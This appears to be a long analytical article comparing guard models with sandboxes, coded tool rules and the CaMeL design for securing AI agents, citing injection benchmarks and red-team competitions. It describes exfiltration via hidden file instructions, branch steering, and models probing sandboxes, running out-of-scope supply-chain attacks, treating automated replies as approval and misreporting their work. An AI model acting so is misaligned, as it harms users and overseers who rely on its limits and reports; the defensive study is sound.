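That conclusion is a little too strong, because a guard can also judge an action by its effect. Auto mode has a hard rule against sending sensitive data outside, so it might stop the upload, but only if it recognised the keys in encoded form. The exercise is therefore better evidence against judging intent than against guards in general. But a ban that ignores what the user wants is already close to containment, the main difference being that a model enforces it.

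After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so they had to add a marker string to the thread that would show if an agent had picked up the prompt.

A more common difficulty, seen in auto mode's misses, is that the record contains only ambiguous evidence of what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action too. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than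 good.

Only about nine of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test got past the classifier, so "most" may be a handful of cases. They still suggest that a guard better at spotting danger would not have helped much. Judging these actions depended on what the user meant, and sometimes only the user can say. The guard could prompt the user, but frequent prompts bring back the approval fatigue that auto mode was built to remove. A code server that rejects all force-pushes to the main branch avoids this problem because it does not interpret the conversation.

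A user can also hide a harmful purpose by dividing the work into requests that each look like ordinary office work. A user planning fraud might ask for a list of a company's suppliers, the layout of its invoices and a polite payment reminder. If the user makes these requests in separate sessions, or to separate agents, no single record shows the fraud, so a guard that reads one session at a time cannot detect it. Someone would have to connect the requests, perhaps by monitoring accounts over weeks.

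This supports the premise that intent can be unreadable, but containment doesn't solve the problem. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that even under strict rules about where data may go, several permitted flows can combine to cause harm. Limits on the agent help only if one of those flows needs something the agent can't reach.

### What persistence does to a small failure rate

On a benchmark built by Gray Swan, Anthropic reports, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works would be

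$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 100$ this gives 9.5%, well above the measured figure. The model may hold up under repeated attack better than this calculation predicts, but there are also explanations less favorable to it.

One is rounding. A single-attempt rate of 0.05% also rounds to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at 0.05% give 4.9%.

Another possibility is that the weakness is concentrated in a few of the benchmark's 19 scenarios. Suppose 18 were completely safe and attacks on the other succeeded 1.9% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt would still be 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would have an 85% chance of breaking the weak one and no chance of breaking the others, an average of 4.5%. The average can therefore be low even if a patient attacker will nearly always succeed on one task, and the published figures don't rule this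 out.

The comparison also doesn't show how much an attacker gains by adapting. The Opus 4.8 system card gives the 100-attempt results for Opus 4.7 as 6.0% with extended thinking and 4.8% without. In it, Anthropic explains that Gray Swan drew on an existing pool of attacks and chose ones that had worked against several models. People had refined these attacks over time, but not in response to what Opus 4.7 did in this test, so "adaptive" describes them only loosely.

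The same system card describes a harder test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on the same scenarios with up to 200 attempts at each. The table compares the results with what we would expect if each attempt were independent and succeeded at the single-attempt rate. It also includes an older result for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests differ, so the rows are not comparable.

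| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7, tool use | about 0.1% | 4.8% to 6.0% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.7, coding, no safeguards | 2.34% | 60% after 200 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7, coding, with safeguards | 0.43% | 25% after 200 | 58% |

In the coding tests of the model with extended thinking, the attacker broke 24 of the 40 scenarios without safeguards and failed in all 200 attempts on the other 16. With safeguards, a single attempt failed more than 99% of the time, but a persistent attacker still broke a quarter of the scenarios. Practising on the same scenarios helped the attacker, though a real attacker who knows which product a company uses can practise too.

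Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, withstood all 200 attempts in every coding scenario when it used extended thinking. But in a separate test where models operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded against it in 3 of 14 scenarios.

How much persistence helps an attacker also depends on whether anyone notices the failed attempts. A company can block a sender whose emails keep setting off its scanner. It is harder to stop an attacker who puts one instruction on a public web page, because every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another try.

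### Files, credentials and networks

Containment makes some actions impossible, or at least very difficult, no matter how the agent has been persuaded. In the February exercise, the theft required a file the agent could read, live keys in that file, and a route to the outside address. Removing any one of these would have prevented it.

1. **Files.** The developer decides which folders the agent can reach. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Apart from a settings folder, the code can reach only the folder the user has chosen. Access can be read-only, full, or full except for deleting. The last of these would have saved the old-looking credentials file that overeager agents deleted in the tidy-up by Qu and colleagues.
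2. **Credentials.** Passwords and keys stay in the computer's own protected store, outside the virtual machine. The machine gets a temporary token with narrower powers, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's account. A secret that never enters the sandbox can't leave it, whether the person after it is an attacker or a careless user.
3. **Network.** The operating system refuses connections except to approved addresses. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in the project folder, but blocks the network by default. Under these settings the agent might still have opened the file of keys, but the upload would have failed.

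These limits also reduce the need for supervision. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, since there is less reason to ask about a command that can't reach anything important. The company also argues that the limits should be strictest for users who can't judge what the agent is doing. A programmer can understand a shell command before approving it, but an office worker usually can't, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary.

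### Written rules on tool calls

A customer-service agent needs its tools, so a sandbox doesn't determine which bookings it may cancel. Hong and colleagues propose symbolic guardrails, which are checks in ordinary program code that run before a tool acts. When an airline's agent calls the cancellation tool, for example, the code looks up the ticket and compares its owner with the customer in the conversation, a comparison that no wording in the conversation can change. It also checks whether the flight has already left. If either check fails, the tool returns an error explaining why, and the agent can try something else.

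To find out how much such rules can cover, they examined the policies for three agents: an airline assistant, a voice assistant for cars and a medical-records assistant. They sorted the requirements by hand and judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as comparing two fields or making the user press a confirmation button. The other five needed code that tracks where information flows or the order of earlier calls.

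They then ran the agents on GPT-5 with and without the rules.

| Agent | Requirements that code can enforce | Runs that broke one, without rules | Tasks completed, without rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the rules in place, no run broke any requirement they covered, but this was guaranteed because the same code that defined a violation also blocked it. The effect on utility is more informative. Completion rose in all three cases, even though people often assume that restrictions make an agent less useful. The airline's two-point gain could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages help by giving an agent a chance to correct a wrong action it would otherwise have finished with.

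There are reasons for some caution about the 74% figure. It counts requirements rather than measuring harm, and the remaining 26% could include the requirements that matter most. Language models wrote the medical policy. The people who judged what code could enforce were also arguing for code, though they consider the figure a lower bound.

All three agents also have a narrow job and a short list of tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks and found that none of the 55 for general-purpose agents set out checkable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks. That makes sense, since it is hard to list in advance everything a coding agent with a shell should not do. The study strongly supports using rules in an airline's booking system, but it gives little indication of how much they could help with Claude Code or Codex.

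### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Sandboxes and rules restrict an agent that may already have been hijacked. CaMeL, a 2025 design by a team that includes two of AgentDojo's creators, is meant to make one kind of hijacking impossible. It divides the work between two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads anything an outsider wrote.

Suppose that a user asks the email assistant to send the meeting notes to whoever requested them that morning.

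1. A planning model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: fetch this morning's emails, find the address of the person who asked for the notes, open the notes, and send them to that address.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program line by line.
3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the emails to a second model, which has no tools. The stranger's instruction to forward passwords.txt reaches this model, but the model can only return an answer. It can't add a step to the program.
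4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the label records where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small piece of code that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The labels are needed because the stranger still has one way to attack. The planted text might cause the second model to return the stranger's address, and the program would then send the notes to the wrong person without any change to its steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what the policy check is meant to block.

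Whether it does so depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in designs of this type, changing untrusted data cannot change any value that the system labels as trusted. In the paper's email example, the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its untrusted label. But the example's policy checks only the subject and the body, so the email goes out. The proof guarantees that the label is right, but a person still has to decide what the policy should do with it. A policy that refused every address taken from an email would be safer but would also prevent the assistant from doing what this user asked.

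CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of utility as comparatively modest. But AgentDojo suits the design because its tools return data in predictable formats, so the planner can write the whole program without seeing any results.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the cost is much higher when the agent works by looking at a screen. The planner can't predict whether a window will be open or a cookie notice will appear, so it has to write a branch for every possibility. Its average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) as an unprotected one.

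Foerster and colleagues report that the strongest agent they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept up to 57% of its performance with the defence in place. Of the 109 tasks it could do without the defence, it solved 62 in at least one of five attempts with the defence, and 31 (28%) on a single attempt. Five attempts are useful only if something can pick out a successful one. The researchers expect the loss of performance to shrink as planning models improve, and the planner did affect their results far more than the model that read the screen.

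The guarantee also covers less in this setting. An attacker can't add an action, but can trick the screen-reading model into choosing the wrong branch of the program the planner has already written. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. They had left out CaMeL's policies because a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to check. The checks they tried instead did not reliably stop the attack.

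CaMeL has two limits in any setting. A user who says "do whatever my manager's email asks" wants untrusted text to determine the agent's actions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. CaMeL also depends on the user's request being trustworthy, as *SoK* notes. In the February exercise, the malicious steps were in the user's request, so the planner would have written them into the program. Only a policy restricting who may receive the keys could then have stopped the theft.

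### Upkeep, permitted routes and meaning

Defenders of model-based checks reply that containment takes a lot of work to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. For example, a user who wants to install one package has to make an exception to the sandbox or give up.

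Claude Cowork shows how exceptions to isolation accumulate. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made the product unusable, so it moved the agent outside and left only the code execution inside. It also moved out the connectors to local programs, partly because some of them had to reach databases on the user's computer. Isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs, but only afterwards.

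The boundary is also software and can have bugs. Outside researchers found that Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a downloaded project could run an attacker's command immediately. Agents also sometimes try to get past the boundary themselves. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tried to get around a block on certain websites in under 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and occasionally succeeded. Anthropic reports similar attempts by Opus 5, one of which failed because the sandbox didn't have the weakness the model was trying to exploit. So the claim that limits hold whatever the model decides is true only of limits that are built correctly, and a more capable agent is likely to be better at finding flaws in the others.

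Even a boundary that works as designed can let stolen data out. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on its approved list. An outside researcher showed how to exploit this with a file containing hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent read the other files in the user's folder and uploaded them to that account. The network check let the upload through because the address was approved.

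Anthropic fixed this by adding a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission to use every function there, including any that accept uploads. Most companies approve addresses for email, file sharing and code hosting services, where an attacker can also have an account. Anthropic had written the failed component itself. The standard virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes held, and Anthropic advises others to rely on these where they can.

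The most basic reply is that coded rules can't judge meaning. Hong and colleagues found that code could not check whether an agent had invented a fact, kept a neutral tone or followed a procedure in a sensible order. The airline, for example, required the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A programmer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but a customer who writes "I want my money back for this delay" would get nothing. Hong and colleagues recommend code wherever a rule can be exact and guard models for the remaining important requirements.

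A general-purpose agent can fail in many ways that file limits, network limits and CaMeL's labels don't prevent. The email assistant has to be able to read the inbox and write a summary, so all three would allow a summary that leaves out the message about the deadline. Only something that understands both the inbox and the summary could notice the omission.

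## Whether more capable models resist attack better

Models have improved quickly at most other tasks, so they might also get better at resisting attack. If each new model were harder to hijack than the last, companies could eventually have safe agents without special training or a guard model.

An agent can be "stronger" in different ways that don't have to go together. It can be more capable, so that it completes harder tasks. Its developer may have trained it to resist attacks, so that it ignores a stranger's instruction in an email. Or it may be better at staying within its authority, so that it asks before deleting a file that merely looks old. Greater capability can even harm the user, because a more capable email assistant is also better at finding the user's passwords if it obeys the stranger.

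### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, compared 13 recent models under the same rules. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attack attempts across 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email and shopping, 15 involved coding, and 8 had the agent operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final message. The competition hid the models' names so that participants couldn't target a particular company.

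Attacks worked on every model, but they succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

To see whether capability explained the difference, the researchers compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Attack success tended to fall as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.31 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect straight-line decline. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

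That is weak evidence that capability helps, but it is also weak evidence that it doesn't, because 13 models are a small sample. For a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ models, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

With $r = -0.31$ and $n = 13$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. Greater capability could be fairly strongly associated with resistance to attack, or more capable models could be slightly easier to attack.

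Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, however, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones: 0.5% of the time for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for the small Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova models show the same pattern. Capability may therefore improve resistance among models that one developer has trained in similar ways, even if it predicts little across developers.

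Meta's SecAlign-70B, the Llama model trained to resist injection, was far less robust than the leading models. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open-weight models (those anyone can download), which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. Training against injection therefore doesn't guarantee strong resistance to attackers who keep revising their attempts. But the competition didn't include the same Llama model without this training, so the training may still have helped a great deal.

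The percentages are a poor guide to the risk in ordinary use. Attackers could read the conversation before writing anything and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and real attackers usually have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. Effort was also uneven, and a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. However, most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160), and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and attack success.

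Ten of the 13 models ran with thinking disabled, so they did not reason step by step before acting. Customers often use these models with thinking enabled, which may make them safer. When the researchers later reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking and 35% without. Thinking alone is not enough, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had it enabled and still ranked last.

The organisers also asked providers to turn off their own filters, so the results apply to models rather than finished products. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition, and its employees helped write the paper, as did employees of OpenAI and Meta.

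### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it to hijack another. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them against all 13 models and two others, leaving out the screen-based attacks for models that can't process images. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The rates are higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

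Attacks on robust models transferred to other models much better than attacks on weak ones. Only 44 attacks in the set were taken from successes against Opus 4.5, but they worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from successes against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to get past strong safety training exploits a deeper weakness in how most models follow instructions. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since an attack has to be unusually good to break Opus 4.5 at all, and participants could reuse on one model what they had learned on another.

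An attack that breaks the most robust model is likely to work on the others too. One participant wrote 63 near-identical attacks that between them succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that runs a less robust model is therefore exposed to attacks designed for other models, and choosing a model slightly more capable than similar ones won't protect it.

These results are noisy because they come from single trials. Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

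### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

An earlier contest, held with an older generation of models, had much the same result on capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the Agent Red Teaming competition, which Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Instructions planted in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly as the user.

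The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the best attacks. The 19 models they tested broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when attacked once per scenario. With ten attack attempts per scenario, most models came close to 100%.

More capable models resisted attacks somewhat better overall, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but was not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. More reasoning before each answer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Newer models were not consistently safer than older ones.

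That last finding is out of date for at least some developers. Claude Opus 4.7 did far better on a later Gray Swan benchmark, even when attackers had 100 attempts. The later benchmark used different scenarios and attacks, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, but the best available model clearly no longer fails in nearly every scenario within ten attempts.

### From safe text to safe tool calls

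Both competitions tested whether outsiders could manipulate an agent. An agent can also break a rule when nobody is attacking it. Developers have focused much of their safety training on what models write in conversation. If that training carried over to tool calls, a model that explains a rule correctly would also obey it.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The rules allowed transfers of up to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums to get around this limit. The researchers gave each model the same requests with and without a transfer tool. Some requests were plain, while others presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency.

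In one example, the user asked for $2,000 to correct an internal error. The model refused and cited the limit when it didn't have the tool, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it did. In a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers, it tried to send the whole $2,000 at once.

The table shows the share of cases in which each model broke the rules or tried to. Llama 3.1 never did either in text, so the table omits the text column.

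| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B, with tool | Mistral 7B, with tool | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Called an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | 0% |
| Requires arithmetic | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claims authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Although the larger model was the safer of the two in text, it broke the rules more often than the smaller one in four of the five rows once it had the tool. Two models from different developers can't establish a trend, but in this case size and good behaviour in conversation clearly did not produce good behaviour with tools.

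Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations, but some of their results don't support so strong a claim. Mistral's violation rate in emergencies was the same with and without the tool. Agreeing to a transfer also achieves little for a chatbot that can't make one, so refusing in text is an easier test. They also argue from one comparison that blocking hides a model's bad intentions. Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%. However, the 41% comes from the version of the bank that let forbidden transfers go through, so blocking can't have lowered it.

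Both models were old by 2026, and one banking task is a narrow basis for general conclusions about agents. Still, *Mind the GAP* and *RAIL Guard* found a similar gap in other models, including GPT-5.2.

### Unauthorised actions by more capable agents

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had planted instructions for the agent to find. It was given a security task with a defined scope, and it went beyond that scope by tampering with software that other people would install, which is called a supply-chain attack.

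According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed supply-chain attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. AISI ran the tests without the cyber classifiers that OpenAI normally uses to block this activity, and no real systems were affected. When AISI reworded the instructions to limit the task explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet.

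Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Ranking the three models only by how often they asked would have put Astra down as the most careful.

Some of the increase probably reflects skill, because an agent that tries to attack something outside its scope and fails isn't counted as having completed an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results from AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, where breaking in was the assignment. Astra succeeded in every completed run, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in none. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have been more willing to overstep than its 6.3% suggests. Whether the increase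 comes from skill or willingness matters little to the software's owner, since a more skilled agent with the same poor judgement does more damage.

AISI's main reservation about its results is that Astra may have behaved differently if it detected signs that its environment was simulated. It might have attacked more freely because nobody could get hurt, or less freely because those signs suggested that someone was watching.

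Agents can also overstep on the real internet, as happened in AISI's own testing. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, again without its cyber classifiers, took two. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5, had resisted every injection in Gray Swan's coding test when it used extended thinking. Developers can evidently make models very hard for outsiders to hijack without making them stay within their task.

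OpenAI disputes that Astra is worse in general. Its own tests found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The security company Socket summarises one of these tests in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the flagged cases, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. But Astra drew more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials.

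OpenAI's figures and AISI's are compatible, because a model can behave better across tens of thousands of tasks and worse on a difficult security problem where it could make progress by attacking someone else's software. A company that uses an agent for routine coding should give more weight to OpenAI's simulation, and one that gives an agent broad access and a hard problem should give more to AISI's figures. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

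### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The day AISI published its results, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and had sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

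The model had improved in other respects. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before finishing a task. It would also carry on without asking the user and use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with respecting limits. An obstacle such as a missing password may be a problem the user wants solved or a limit the user wants respected, and rewarding an agent for persistence can teach it to ignore the difference.

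OpenAI did not abandon the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to find the cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This suggests that OpenAI thinks staying in scope depends on training and won't come simply from making a model larger.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. It took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's simulated company network, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of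 its reports to the user. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. The new model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra but little or no better at keeping to the user's limits.

### How much of the improvement is due to training

People who expect better models to solve the problem can point to progress against injection. On the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 16% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because some of the attacks were chosen from those that had already succeeded against it. But the researchers took at most nine attacks per model from each scenario, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, it would have failed on about 36% of the rest, more than twice Gemini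 3 Pro's 16%.

Gemini 3 Pro was more capable and also had newer training, so its result can't separate the effects of the two. Experiments that retrain a single model separate them better. When OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source, human attackers succeeded about two-thirds less often, and the model did not become more capable.

The Meta-SecAlign tests give a rough idea of how capability affects resistance to attack without added training. Before that training, Qwen3.6-27B completed many more AgentDojo tasks than the older Llama 3.3, but it also carried out more of the attackers' goals. An agent that struggles with tool calls will often fail to carry out an attack too. After the training, attacks rarely succeeded against either model. Training made far more difference than the choice of model in these tests, although the attacks were fixed in advance and the two models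 differ in more than capability.

Dziemian and colleagues similarly conclude from their 13 models that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its capability. They infer this from differences between developers, who disclose little about how they train their commercial models. Models in a family also share data and design, so training against attack may not explain the whole difference.

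Capability could still matter by making training against attack more effective. A model that understands a long conversation well should be better at telling a user's request from a stranger's, once training has taught it to treat the two differently. That would explain why Opus 4.5 did better than the smaller models in its family. A developer could test this by giving models of different sizes the same training and comparing how well they resist new attacks. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that capability may help when combined with robustness training but can't replace it.

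Developers also have to repeat the work with each release. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and had to adjust which high-risk requests it refuses. A company that waits for a better model relies on the developer to notice such a regression before customers do.

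## Whether a guard must be as capable as the agent it checks

A prompted guard is a general-purpose model, so it gets better or worse with the same releases as the agent. If only a strong general-purpose model can judge tool calls, supporters of guards and supporters of the primary model need much the same progress and have less to disagree about. The guard would still have two advantages, because it isn't trying to finish the task and its builders can choose what it reads. OpenAI's researchers seem close to this view. Trębacz and colleagues want both monitors and agents to withstand attacks and to have common sense.

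The choice between relying on the agent's own model and adding a separate guard matters more if a small specialised guard can check the agent well enough. A company could then retrain its guard within hours, as StepGuard's developers did, without waiting for the next model release. Published tests support using small guards on cases like those in their training data, but provide much less support for using them on other cases.

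### General models against specialised guards

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, compared 13 prompted guards with 7 specialised ones on more than 1,000 agent sessions. The researchers, from the Taiwanese security company CyCraft and National Taiwan University, made the unsafe sessions by editing harmless ones:

1. Five models worked through multi-step tasks from a public test of tool use, and the researchers kept only the sessions without errors.
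2. For each step, and for each of 12 kinds of risk, an automatic check determined whether the risk could plausibly arise there.
3. Code then edited the session to introduce the risk, for example by adding a secret key to a call to a weather tool.
4. The session ended at the edited step, so the guard had to judge the tool call before it ran.

Two of the 12 risks are prompt injections and three are leaks of private data. The other seven, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a tool whose description contradicts its name, are closer to mistakes than to attacks.

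In the simplest test, each guard judged whether sessions were safe or unsafe without being given a list of the risks. The table shows six of the guards. Each catch rate is the average of the 12 published category results, and these averages don't always match the paper's own.

| Guard | Kind | Unsafe sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Specialised | 14% | 2% |
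| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | Specialised | 7% | 1% |
| Google Cloud's guard | Specialised | 91% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | General | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 92% | 83% |

The open specialised guards approved nearly everything, while most general models flagged almost all of it. Llama Guard 3 caught every leak of a user's personal information but only 2% of the injections in tool results. No guard's accuracy reached 60% when averaged over unsafe and harmless sessions, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding definitions of the risks raised the best score to only about 63%.

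Some general models did far better when they had to choose between "harmless" and four broad types of risk than when they were asked only whether a session was safe or unsafe. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, wrongly flagged 16% of harmless sessions, down from 86%, and named the right type of risk in 83% of unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the categories lead a model to check for particular faults instead of making a vague judgement. But the change didn't help every model, and Gemini 3 Flash still flagged 58% of the harmless sessions.

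Chen and colleagues conclude that general models consistently outperform specialised guards, but their results don't fully support this. The test with four types of risk included no specialised guards, because most of them can answer only in a fixed format. In the safe-or-unsafe test, the five open specialised guards scored higher overall than all but one of the general models, although those guards caught very little. Only one specialised guard, from Amazon, could sort sessions into all 12 risks, and it ranked third of 14.

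The advantage of a general model in these tests is flexibility, because an operator can describe a new risk in the instructions and ask for an answer in those terms. The model doesn't have to be large. Qwen3 scored 81% with 4 billion parameters, 84% with 14 billion and 77% with 32 billion. However, the commercial models tested were all small versions, so the results don't show what the strongest models could do.

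Chen and colleagues also looked for abilities that predict a good guard. Scores on TraceSafe rose with scores on a test of spotting errors in text written from structured data (a correlation of 0.79) and on a coding test (0.63). They were almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance (0.05). The researchers argue that a guard must understand nested data and tool descriptions before it can reason about danger, and that ordinary safety training doesn't teach this.

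The choice of risks probably exaggerates the effect, since most of the 12 risks involve mismatches between a call and the tool's description. The near-zero correlation is also uncertain. If it was calculated from the 13 general models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.52 to 0.58, so safety training could still matter a lot.

Guards were more accurate on sessions with 15 or more steps than on those with five, so the results don't support the common worry that small guards lose accuracy on long sessions.

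### A small guard with a library of rules

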